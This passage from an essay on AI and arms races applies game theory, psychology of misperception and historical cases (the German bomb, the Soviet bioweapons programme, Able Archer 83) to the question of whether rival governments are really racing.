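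### Why private agreement is not enough

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Rubinstein shows that both governments may still race even after they have seen convincing evidence of danger and told each other so. The argument below is his, but it uses the payoffs given above.

The danger, c, is either 1 or 4. If c is 1, racing is best whatever the rival does. If c is 4, the states are in a stag hunt, and each needs to be 60 percent confident that the other will restrain itself before doing the same. At first, both think c is at least as likely to be 1 as 4, and only A can find out its value. If c is 4, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms that it received the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. On average, the computers send about a hundred messages between them, and each government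 can see how many its own computer has sent.

1. If A learns that c is 1, it races.
2. If B receives nothing, the likeliest reason by far is that c is 1, so B expects A to race and races too.
3. If A sends its first message and gets no reply, either the message was lost or B's confirmation was. The first is slightly more likely, because B could confirm only if the message arrived. A therefore thinks there is a 50.25 percent chance that B heard nothing and will race. Its confidence in B is at most 49.75 percent, so A races.
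4. If B receives the first message, confirms it and hears no more, there is a 50.25 percent chance that its confirmation was lost. A would then be in the position just described and would race, so B races.

The same reasoning applies after two confirmations or two hundred. Both governments know that c is 4, and each may know that the other knows, but both race and each gets 2 when it could have had 6.

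A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and one delivered message is enough for that. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds only one of these layers, so no finite exchange can produce common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, reports that the failure persists with more realistic timing, and among larger groups that meet in public but never all together.

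Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. The usual objection is that real people would coordinate after a few messages, because they seldom reason more than about three levels deep. Someone who has received ten confirmations will probably consider the matter settled, and that can change what a more careful reasoner does. If at least 60 percent of governments would hold back after ten confirmations, a government sure that its rival had received that many should hold back too.

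The failure also depends on how much trust the states need. If c is 5 instead of 4, they need 48 percent confidence and can reach 49.75 percent, so both can safely restrain after the first message, although both racing remains an equilibrium. The argument is therefore weaker when the danger is very large than when it is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

The problem can arise even without unreliable messages. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) consider two countries that each receive slightly inaccurate evidence about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Both may be certain that it is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, yet still race. Suppose one country has the weakest evidence on which either would hold back. It thinks there is an even chance that its rival's evidence is weaker still, in which case the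 rival will race. If it needs more than even odds that the rival will hold back, it races too, so no evidence is strong enough for either country to hold back. With k at zero, this happens in two of their examples whenever c is less than twice d, or below 4.8 in the running figures.

Talking helps less in Acharya and Ramsay's model than in Baliga and Sjöström's. It makes no difference if only one side can speak, and under some conditions it fails even if both can. Each state in Baliga and Sjöström's model has private costs that it could reveal, while both states in Acharya and Ramsay's are trying to judge the same outside fact. Governments arguing about AI face both problems, since they are unsure of each other's motives and of the danger itself.

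### When it helps to know how close the rival is

Governments are also unsure how far their rivals have got. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing more about rivals' progress could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that whether it does depends on how much a small lead is worth.

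In the model, each of two states starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. That level of safety is subtracted from the state's performance in the race and, if the state wins, is the probability that it avoids a disaster affecting both. Decisiveness is how reliably better performance brings victory. When decisiveness is high, a slight edge nearly guarantees success, but when it is low, luck largely determines the winner, so cutting corners on safety gains little.

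When states reveal their capabilities, they compete less if the gap turns out to be wide, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, while the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they turn out to be close, they cut corners to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and losing is 90 percent as bad as disaster, a leader with a known advantage of 0.9 or more takes no risk. With an advantage of 0.45, the leader accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster, and with an advantage of 0.09, a 90 percent risk.

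When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which suspect they are behind and take risks to make up for it. Openness removes some of that fear, but its overall effect depends on decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In one of the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. Publishing capabilities could therefore make a race safer at the start but more dangerous near the end.

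The historical examples fit the model but are too few and too selectively chosen to test it. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a comparable rush among its rivals. Other differences between the cases, such as the prestige at stake in space, could explain the contrast equally well.

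Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Their model divides responsibility for safety between the two states, so each gets less protection from its own caution and takes less care. This does not conflict with the earlier result that a state may stay out of the race when k, the extra danger from a second racer, is large, because k adds to the total danger and does not divide responsibility for safety.

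They assume that both states agree on how decisive the race is. If one state thinks a small lead will settle the contest, it has reason to cut corners. A rival that knows this may do the same, even if it thinks the lead matters very little.

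## What people believe their rivals want

Two states that both fear catastrophe can end up racing if each thinks the other wants to win. Psychologists have looked for this mistake since the Cold War by asking people what they want from a conflict and what they think the other side wants.

### Senators and stand-ins for Soviet leaders

Scholars often modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this assumption by surveying the US Senate. Respondents rated four outcomes, one for each combination of arming and disarming by the two countries. For the Soviet side, Plous used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed both countries' political declarations.

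Each side ranked mutual disarmament first but believed the other most wanted to be armed alone. These answers did not fit the prisoner's dilemma, and Plous called the pattern a perceptual dilemma.

The evidence is stronger for what Americans thought of the Soviet Union than for what Soviet leaders wanted. Surrogates for those leaders may know the government well and still misjudge what it wants, and governments can make official declarations they don't mean. Senators may also have given the answer that sounded best. If respondents on both sides overstated their wish to disarm, the superpowers could have been in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and judged each other's preferences correctly.

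A government that knows only what its rival wants most cannot tell whether a show of resolve would work. Being armed alone is a state's first choice in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. But a rival that thinks the game is chicken will back down if it is sure the other side will arm, while one that thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma will arm anyway.

Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners more often saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers than the perceptual dilemma Plous described, and many thought both countries were aggressive. As outsiders, they had less reason than Americans or Russians to flatter either side, but they were guessing at the preferences of two foreign governments.

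In a later experiment, Plous (1987) placed people in one of the two games and varied the strategy they faced. When that strategy kept to the status quo, players in both games remained competitive in their attitudes, emotions and behaviour. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the payoffs used earlier, where a stag-hunt state answers restraint with restraint and an arms-race state does not. An initiative can therefore reveal which game the rival is in, although a real government would risk more than a player in a laboratory. Plous compared the two models again in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), published after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

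### The games people see in a conflict

A two-by-two game has four outcomes, which each side can rank in 24 orders, so the two sides' rankings can be combined in 576 ways. *Mind Games* (Halevy, Chou and Murnighan, 2012) found that at least 70 percent of people fitted the situations they were shown into just four of these games, as Nir Halevy discussed in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Random answers would do so less than 3 percent of the time. The result matters because simple two-by-two games would be a poor guide to what people think if they imagined conflicts in hundreds of different ways.

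The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, assurance (another name for the stag hunt) and maximizing difference. In maximizing difference, each side does best by cooperating and would compete only to finish ahead of the other. This game closely resembles the restraint-dominant game. *Mental Models at Work* describes earlier research in which people used a similarly small set of games for both real and simulated conflicts.

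*Games Groups Play* (Halevy, Chou and Murnighan, 2011) proposed that parties may describe the same conflict between groups as different games, and that their descriptions affect how they act and what they get. The researchers considered the evidence at that point only initial support for this idea.

The third of the seven studies in *Mind Games* found that the game a negotiator saw was related to how far they thought one side's gain must be the other's loss. In the next three, the perceived game influenced whether people cooperated, considered the other side's perspective and used deception, which in turn affected how the conflict turned out. The seventh found that the game one person had in mind also affected how their counterpart saw them and what the counterpart expected from the negotiation. One side's belief about the game can therefore spread to the other before either has made a concession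 or a threat.

In this method, as in Plous's survey, the researchers supplied the options and participants had to express their hopes and fears as ratings or ranks. Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024), in *Subjective game structures*, tried to avoid both limitations. They gave 141 students at the University of Haifa short descriptions of invented conflicts, many of them between countries or ethnic groups. Each student took one side, thought of two courses of action for each party and wrote down the consequences of every combination. The student then rated these consequences for both parties by choosing pictures, such as jars holding different amounts of sand, and the researchers converted the choices into payoffs. About a week later, 121 of the students repeated the exercise.

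Fischer and colleagues scored how strategically similar a student's two games were, on a scale that runs up to 10. Pairs of random games average about 5.4. Games that a student produced in the same session with different sets of pictures scored between 8.6 and 9.3. After a week, the score depended heavily on the conflict. It was 8.4 for two countries that needed each other's natural resources, but no better than chance for a kibbutz divided over private property (5.3) and a country divided over a drug cartel (5.2).

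The samples were small (the kibbutz comparison used 25 students), and students reading about an imaginary dispute have less reason to hold a settled view than officials working on a real one. Still, people who answer a single survey may change their view of the game within a week. An analyst who builds a hypergame from such a survey should check later that the respondents still see the same game.

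### Judging a rival by oneself or by its reputation

People who cannot observe a rival's preferences have to guess them. *Mind-reading in strategic interaction* (Ames, Weber and Zou, 2012) compares two ways of doing so: projection, in which people assume the other side wants what they themselves would want, and stereotyping, in which they rely on a general belief about the other side's group. Across four studies, people who saw the other party as more similar to themselves projected more and stereotyped less.

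The first study extended Plous's work to the United States and China. Americans gave their own preferences over four outcomes of a military conflict, then predicted those of the average Chinese citizen. The other studies used a prisoner's dilemma with members of another group, an ultimatum game between men and women, and a task involving a principal and an agent. In the last one, the researchers varied how similar the other party seemed, so the evidence is experimental as well as correlational.

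Projection and stereotyping can both lead to the errors described earlier. A stag-hunt government that projects its own fears onto an arms-race rival will hold back alone. If it relies on a stereotype of the rival as ruthless, it may race against a government that shares its fears. Seeing the rival as similar therefore helps only if the two are similar in the respect that matters. Two arms-race governments that project will read each other correctly, and both will race.

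Fischer and colleagues use a theory in which similarity between players affects the choice itself. A player who thinks the rival will probably make the same choice compares mutual restraint with mutual racing and gives less weight to the other two outcomes. With the arms-race payoffs used earlier (7.4 for racing alone, 6 for joint restraint, 5 for joint racing and 2.6 for restraining alone), such a player would hold back if it thought the rival was more than 83 percent likely to match its choice. Under standard game theory, this reasoning is wrong when the two choose separately, because racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier research in which the theory predicted people's behaviour. A leader might well think this way, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

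### Competitors who create their own evidence

Beliefs about opponents also come from experience, which can mislead. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperative people believe some others are cooperative and some competitive, whereas competitive people believe everyone else is competitive.

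One explanation for why competitive people expect others to compete is that they bring out the behaviour they expect. A cooperative person who meets a competitor soon starts competing in self-defence, so the competitor sees one more competitive opponent. Cooperators meet both kinds of people and can tell them apart.

Cooperators and competitors can have very different experiences of the same population. Suppose half of all players always compete, and the other half start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move. Everyone plays ten rounds with each of many partners. A cooperator finds that partners cooperate half the time. A competitor sees one cooperative move from each cooperator and none from other competitors, so its partners cooperate only 5 percent of the time. Both counts are correct, but the competitor's does not account for its own effect on its partners.

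Projection could explain part of this pattern, since competitive people who assume that others are like them will expect competition even before they have played. But projection alone would lead cooperators to expect cooperation from everybody, and according to Kelley and Stahelski they expect a mixture. Both explanations can be true, and they have different implications. More contact with other people might correct a mistaken projection, but competitors who keep competing will see more evidence that seems to confirm their mistaken belief.

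An arms-race state facing a stag-hunt rival is in much the same position as the competitor, because its own racing makes the rival race.

### Why experience may not correct the error

A wrong belief about how a rival would respond to a move can last indefinitely if nobody makes that move. In a Nash equilibrium, each player in effect correctly judges how the others would respond if it chose differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, relaxes this requirement. Each player still does the best it can given its beliefs, but those beliefs have to match only what the player observes.

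Suppose State A chooses first and State B sees A's choice before answering. Both hold the stag-hunt view, with c at 5 and k at zero, so B would answer racing with racing and restraint with restraint. But A believes B will race whatever A does, so it expects −1.4 from restraint and 1 from racing, and it races. B races in reply, and A gets the 1 it expected. If A had held back, B would have too, and each would have received 6. A is wrong only about how B would answer restraint, and it doesn't discover this because it never sees B's answer to restraint.

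A could find out by holding back once. Compared with racing, it would gain 5 if B also held back and lose 2.4 if B did not. In a single contest, A would hold back if it thought B was more than about 32 percent likely to do the same. Over ten rounds with the same payoffs in each, a 5 percent chance would be enough, because A could return to racing after one bad result. Governments therefore have good reason to experiment when the stakes are spread over many small rounds, but much less room to do so if they expect one breakthrough in AI to settle everything. An experiment also fails if the rival does not notice the restraint or thinks it is a trick.

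*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar cycle in AI policy, arguing that competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes countries insecure. It also says the idea of an arms race appeals to people because it offers a clear enemy, decisive action and the prospect of victory. The cycle would be a self-confirming error only if at least one government were wrong about how the other would respond to restraint, because if both would race anyway, their rhetoric is accurate.

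Trying restraint may still not help a government that cannot make sense of the result. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016), Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo model players who consider only a limited set of explanations, which may not include the true one. Each player acts on whichever explanation best fits the evidence, and its actions affect the evidence it sees next. In equilibrium, those actions produce evidence that the same explanation still fits best, so the player keeps acting on it.

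Suppose A and B compete in many areas of technology, and B always matches what A does. A considers only theories in which B has a fixed tendency to race, whatever A does. A races in nine areas out of ten and holds back in the tenth because of a budget cut. B does the same, so A concludes that B has a 10 percent tendency to hold back. That is far below the 48 percent that a state needs when c is 5 and k is zero, so A goes on racing. B held back in the same area as A, but A treats this as chance because none of its theories links B's choices to its own.

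The same faulty theory could also keep the peace. If A held back in nine areas out of ten, B would too, and A would conclude that B was naturally restrained and have good reason to keep holding back. Whether A's mistake leads to a race depends on how the two states began.

More data would not correct A's mistake, since data on another hundred areas would only make A surer of the 90 percent figure. To correct it, A would have to consider that B was reacting to A. By contrast, a government in a self-confirming equilibrium may have a good theory and lack only the observation that would change its mind.

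### Jervis's hypotheses on misperception

Jervis's 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* suggests why governments might overlook their own influence. It hypothesises that leaders overestimate their influence when another state does what they want, but attribute its behaviour to internal motives when they dislike it. Such a government will attribute a rival's slowing down to its own firmness, and a rival's speeding up to the rival's ambition. This is very close to the restriction on A's theories in the example above.

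Other hypotheses are also relevant to the perceptual dilemma. Jervis proposed that states tend to see others as more hostile, centralized and coordinated than they are. A remark by one general or company director can then look like part of a national plan. Leaders who are not trying to hide their intentions also tend to assume that others can see those intentions. A government that wants only safety may therefore be unable to believe that a rival fears it, and take the rival's build-up as a sign of aggression.

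He also proposed that people fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, and that this is easier when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces. If this is right, several small concessions may change a rival's mind less than one large concession of the same total size, because the rival can explain away each small one. This complicates the advice to begin with small experiments, which let a state learn about its rival while giving up the least but may also be the least convincing to the rival.

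Jervis's later essay, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, considers how two states would behave if both wanted only security. Each would worry that the other might mistake reasonableness for weakness, and would probably suspect that a friendly gesture was meant to lull it. Each would expand only if it thought this vital to its security, but would expect its rival to seize every chance. Jervis adds that behaviour alone is rarely enough to show whether two states are in this position.

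Jervis illustrated these general hypotheses with diplomatic history and psychology, but they do not show how often governments make each error. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* measures one such bias by counting references to power in written sources. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents exaggerated these references when reporting the other side's statements and toned them down when reporting their own side's. American and Soviet newspapers did not do this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the bias is not inevitable in a dangerous crisis. Two crises cannot show whether the bias helps to cause wars or merely accompanies them. The study of 1962 also covered only newspapers, which may differ from what leaders read in private.

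### When the rival really is hostile

Some analysts think this focus on misperception distracts from the obvious explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that America's adversaries arm mainly because their political goals are hostile. In its view, these states use arms control to gain an advantage over the United States, and Americans who expect them to honour agreements are projecting their own good intentions onto governments that do not share them, which is the opposite of the mistake Plous described.

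The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) accepts that American and Soviet weapons programmes influenced each other but denies that the United States was ever the main cause of an arms race. It cites times when the Soviet Union built up its forces after American inaction, and others when it did not respond to an American build-up. It also argues that blaming American actions for the arms race treats other governments as unable to decide for themselves what their security required.

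If the institute is right about these episodes, one side held back while the other raced, which is close to the experiment missing from a self-confirming equilibrium. This counts against the idea that Soviet leaders were simply waiting for a sign of American restraint. It is not conclusive, because a government with stag-hunt preferences would also keep building if it had failed to notice the American pause or expected it to end soon. But explaining every case of unreturned restraint this way makes the perceptual dilemma impossible to disprove. Proponents of the theory should specify in advance how visible and lasting a pause must be before a rival's refusal to match it counts as evidence of hostility.

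States that understand each other well can still go to war if their aims really conflict (Jervis 1988). If a survey found that each side correctly believed the other wanted dominance, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or perhaps a deadlock.

To tell whether a state was right about what its rival wanted, a researcher needs to know what the rival would have done if that state had held back. Private records of leaders' plans for that case are better evidence than public statements, but historians usually have to wait decades to read them.

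## Historical rivals who misread the contest

Historians can now compare what some twentieth-century rivals believed about each other with records that were secret at the time. The comparison shows whether a government misjudged what its rival could do, was doing or wanted, and gives some idea of the consequences. The cases below are the Allied fear of a German atomic bomb, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the war scare of 1983.

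### A race with a rival that was barely running

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead American atomic research, wrote that he did not see how the United States could catch up with Germany "unless they have overlooked some possibilities that we recognize". *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that American scientists agreed they were behind. Their estimates of the German lead ran from six months to three years.

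They had good reasons for this belief. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and in 1939 a German physicist discussed its use in weapons, first in a scientific journal and then in a newspaper. Peter Debye, who had directed Berlin's leading physics institute, reached America in January 1940 and said that practically every German expert on atomic physics was going in and out of his old building. Germany had since captured uranium and Europe's only working plant for heavy water, which slows down neutrons in a reactor. Werner Heisenberg, whom American physicists considered the natural leader of a German bomb project, had toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down every job offer and gone home. There was even a second-hand report that the Germans had already achieved a chain reaction, which they never did.

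By the time Compton wrote, Germany had decided against a large programme. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, German Army Ordnance asked its scientists in the winter of 1941–42 when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon, so the army kept the work at laboratory scale. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a bomb to June 1942, the month of Compton's letter, when Heisenberg expressed his doubts to a military delegation. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put Germany's wartime spending on nuclear research at about 10 million marks, compared with the 2 billion it spent on the V-2 rocket.

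Historians still argue about whether Germany's wartime nuclear project was a bomb programme. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists worked hard with what they had, but the state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Popp and colleagues reply that no one in Germany worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had done so in a few days in 1940, and their memorandum gave the British government something to act on. Both accounts agree that Germany never built the factories, so the dispute matters more for the German scientists' reputations than for the size of the threat.

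The Allies misjudged Germany's own estimate of how soon a bomb could be ready. German leaders expected the war to be over before a bomb could affect it, so in the terms used earlier, they put the racing advantage, d, close to zero. The Americans had concluded that a bomb was feasible in time and assumed that physicists as good as Heisenberg must have concluded the same, though Compton had named in his letter the exception that turned out to be true. The Allies were right that Hitler wanted to win the war by any means he could find. American scientists had also not badly misjudged what Germany could do in the laboratory, since Walker considers the two countries' projects comparable until the summer of 1942.

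German leaders were wrong too. Houghton writes that Hitler knew nothing about the American and British programmes. Heisenberg had told officials that the Americans were probably working on fission, but he was asking for money at the time and does not seem to have expected them to succeed. When he and nine other interned scientists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, according to transcripts quoted in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013). Like the French generals who dismissed an attack through the Ardennes, the Germans had thought of the decisive move and ruled it out as impractical.

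### What the Allies could have known, and why they carried on

Some Allied scientists suspected early, and correctly, that Germany had no crash programme. Peierls reached that conclusion in Britain during the first years of the war by reading German physics journals. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. But in March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind and warned that their ignorance might be feigned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) cites a history of the war according to which the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and the Americans a year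 later.

Firmer proof came from the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out what German scientists had been doing. It reached Strasbourg in November 1944, and its scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured letters there. HistoryNet quotes his conclusion that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time, and his surprise at the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise". Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, later estimated that the Germans had achieved about five percent of what the Americans had.

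Some doubt remained even after this. In December 1944 an American agent named Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, carrying a pistol and instructions to kill Heisenberg if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. Berg talked to him after dinner and decided they were not.

The American project continued at full speed, partly because of momentum and partly because the bomb had acquired new purposes. Popp and colleagues describe the momentum as immense by 1944. Alex Wellerstein, a historian quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual change from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use, with attention moving to Japan. The Alsos mission grew after Strasbourg and took on the new task of keeping German uranium and physicists out of Soviet hands.

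For the scientists, the news from Germany was close to proof that their rival had stopped. Anyone building the bomb only because Hitler might get one first now had no reason to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that others with the same motive stayed, most often because they wanted to see whether the theory worked. He recalls that some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story, which became public only when Rotblat told it in 1985.

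Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A recollection published four decades later is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what Houghton found in the files. Groves had been under orders since 1942 to keep the work secret from the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and one of his security officers later said that intelligence staff had regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning. But by late 1944 Washington was facing a different opponent from the one that had prompted the project, and expected to face another, so it would be too simple to conclude that it had always wanted the bomb whatever Germany did.

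*Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who work on the risks of AI, argues that the mistake led to nuclear weapons perhaps a decade early. It suggests that governments might have had a better chance of agreeing on international control if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is guesswork, as the essay partly acknowledges, because other governments knew about fission and might have started their own programmes after the war.

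Even if the cost was that large, the original decision may have been right. Suppose that a German nuclear monopoly would have been fifty times as bad as building a bomb needlessly, and that an Allied bomb would have prevented that harm. A 2 percent chance of a German bomb was then enough to justify the project, and the evidence in 1942 pointed to a much higher chance. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs with an all-out effort from mid-1940. But this defence no longer applied after the Strasbourg findings, so the case for continuing after that has to rest on Japan or the Soviet Union.

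### A treaty that one side kept

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). President Nixon did not wait for a Soviet promise. The biologist Matthew Meselson thought it foolish to develop germ weapons when the country already had megaton nuclear weapons, and Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson, brought his reports to the president (Cross 2021). On this reasoning, restraint was better whatever Moscow did. This differs from the mutual-suicide view because it depends less on a shared danger than on the weapons adding almost nothing to American power, which makes d very small.

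The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Around 1972, Soviet leaders decided to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains, according to National Defense University Press (2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that this became the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has had. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

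For about twenty years, one side held back while the other raced. In the hypergames above, the state that holds back alone does very badly. The United States was better protected because it kept its nuclear weapons and could still deter an attack.

The lesson of the case depends on why the Soviet Union cheated. If its leaders would have accepted a real ban but thought the Americans were cheating, proof of American restraint should have stopped them. If they wanted to be the only side with the banned weapons, the same proof would have made cheating more attractive. And if ministries and laboratories kept the programme going to serve their own interests, what the Americans did hardly mattered.

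The best evidence for fear comes from a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to a summary in the Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), American intelligence officers spread false stories that may have convinced Soviet leaders that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons. At the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. *Are you really in a race?* adds that Moscow thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would break the treaty.

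This makes it likely that fear enlarged the programme, but a mistake about anthrax does not explain everything else. Fear alone also does not easily explain the secrecy. A government that wants to deter a cheating rival has some reason to reveal that it is armed, since a hidden arsenal deters no one. Hidden weapons are more useful to a government that wants an advantage, although a frightened government might also keep some in reserve, hiding them to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a treaty it had just signed.

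The programme's long life suggests that institutional interests helped sustain it. It began in about 1928, when the United States was not a factor, and continued under the Russian Federation after the Soviet Union collapsed. But political leaders also directed it. The decision of about 1972 came from the highest political level, and Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, likewise starts from political leaders' orders. The most plausible account is that leaders and scientists already wanted the programme, and a false belief about America gave them a further reason to expand it.

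If the account of the false stories is right, the Americans also undermined their own show of restraint. They had destroyed their stockpile and converted the factories, which was about as convincing as restraint could be without inspections, which the convention did not require. But while one part of the government was showing Moscow that the programme was over, another was encouraging it to believe that the programme continued. Moscow therefore had good reason to trust whichever version it already expected.

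Each side therefore misread what the other was doing. Some Soviet officials thought the United States was still racing, and the United States had signed a treaty with a government that was about to expand its biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists produced microbes designed to escape detection and anthrax that resists several drugs. Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe these strains are probably still in the freezers of Russian military laboratories.

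### The autumn of 1983

In the biological weapons case the Soviet Union misjudged what the United States was doing, but in 1983 it could see that well enough and had to judge why. Soviet intelligence had been running Operation RYAN since 1981, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. By 1983, according to The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*, the United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in five or six minutes. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a plan for missile defences, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Then in November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

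The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified documents, found at least four elements in the exercise that earlier ones had lacked, although some writers have argued that it was too routine to frighten anyone. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* recounts that the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its forces and suspended air traffic during the exercise, then stood down when it ended.

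How frightened Soviet leaders were is still disputed, and American officials disagreed about it at the time. The strongest document supporting the view that the danger was real is a top secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made public in 2015. The board thought the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the board concluded Soviet leaders believed the Americans were seeking superiority for a possible first strike. The board gave weight to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and reported on Soviet fears in early 1984.

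Other declassified records cast doubt on the danger. A CIA review played it down in 1984. An official editorial note posted by the National Security Archive shows that intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 differed in their conclusions, and that some analysts thought Moscow did not expect war soon, even if its propaganda suggested otherwise.

These assessments partly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A government can believe that its rival is working towards the ability to strike first without expecting an attack this month. The Soviet Union also had a reason to sound afraid, since public alarm in Western Europe might have kept the Pershing missiles out. Raising the alert level of an entire military is a bigger commitment than talk, so it is better evidence of real fear, but cautious commanders might do that during any large enemy exercise. Gordievsky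 knew what the KGB was telling its officers, but the leadership may not have believed it. Officers ordered to look for signs of an attack also tend to find some, so their reports partly reflect what Moscow had asked for.

On balance, the documents are stronger evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions than that they expected an attack during Able Archer. The board's report carries weight because its members could read secret intelligence from several years, but it was still an American interpretation of what Soviet leaders thought.

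Even the weaker conclusion means that each government misread the other. Soviet officials suspected that an exercise was part of a plan for a first strike. Many American officials thought their peaceful intentions were obvious, an error Jervis had described in 1968, so they took Soviet alarm for propaganda.

Reagan came to doubt that assumption. After learning of the intelligence reports, he concluded that the Soviets might be "scared of us" and said he would like to explore this with them face to face, according to documents the National Security Archive posted for the war scare's thirtieth anniversary. In hypergame terms, he moved from level 1 to level 2 by allowing that the rival might see a different game. He only had to accept that the fear might be sincere, whether or not it was justified. His change of mind is part of the background to the thaw after 1985.

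The error created a risk of nuclear war that nobody can quantify. The risk may have been lower because American intelligence largely missed the Soviet alarm during the exercise. If Washington had noticed the Soviet alert and raised its own in response, it would have given Soviet intelligence the kind of sign it was looking for.

### Errors that a count can correct

During the missile gap scare of the late 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled official predictions of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about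 forty. *Are you really in a race?*, which draws on Ellsberg's memoir, suggests that the scare brought forward the building of long-range missiles by around five years.

This was an error about capabilities, and better intelligence corrected it. No comparable remedy was available in 1983. Soviet officers could have known the exact number and range of the Pershing missiles and still been unsure whether the Americans meant to deter an attack or launch one, because the missiles would have been the same in either case.

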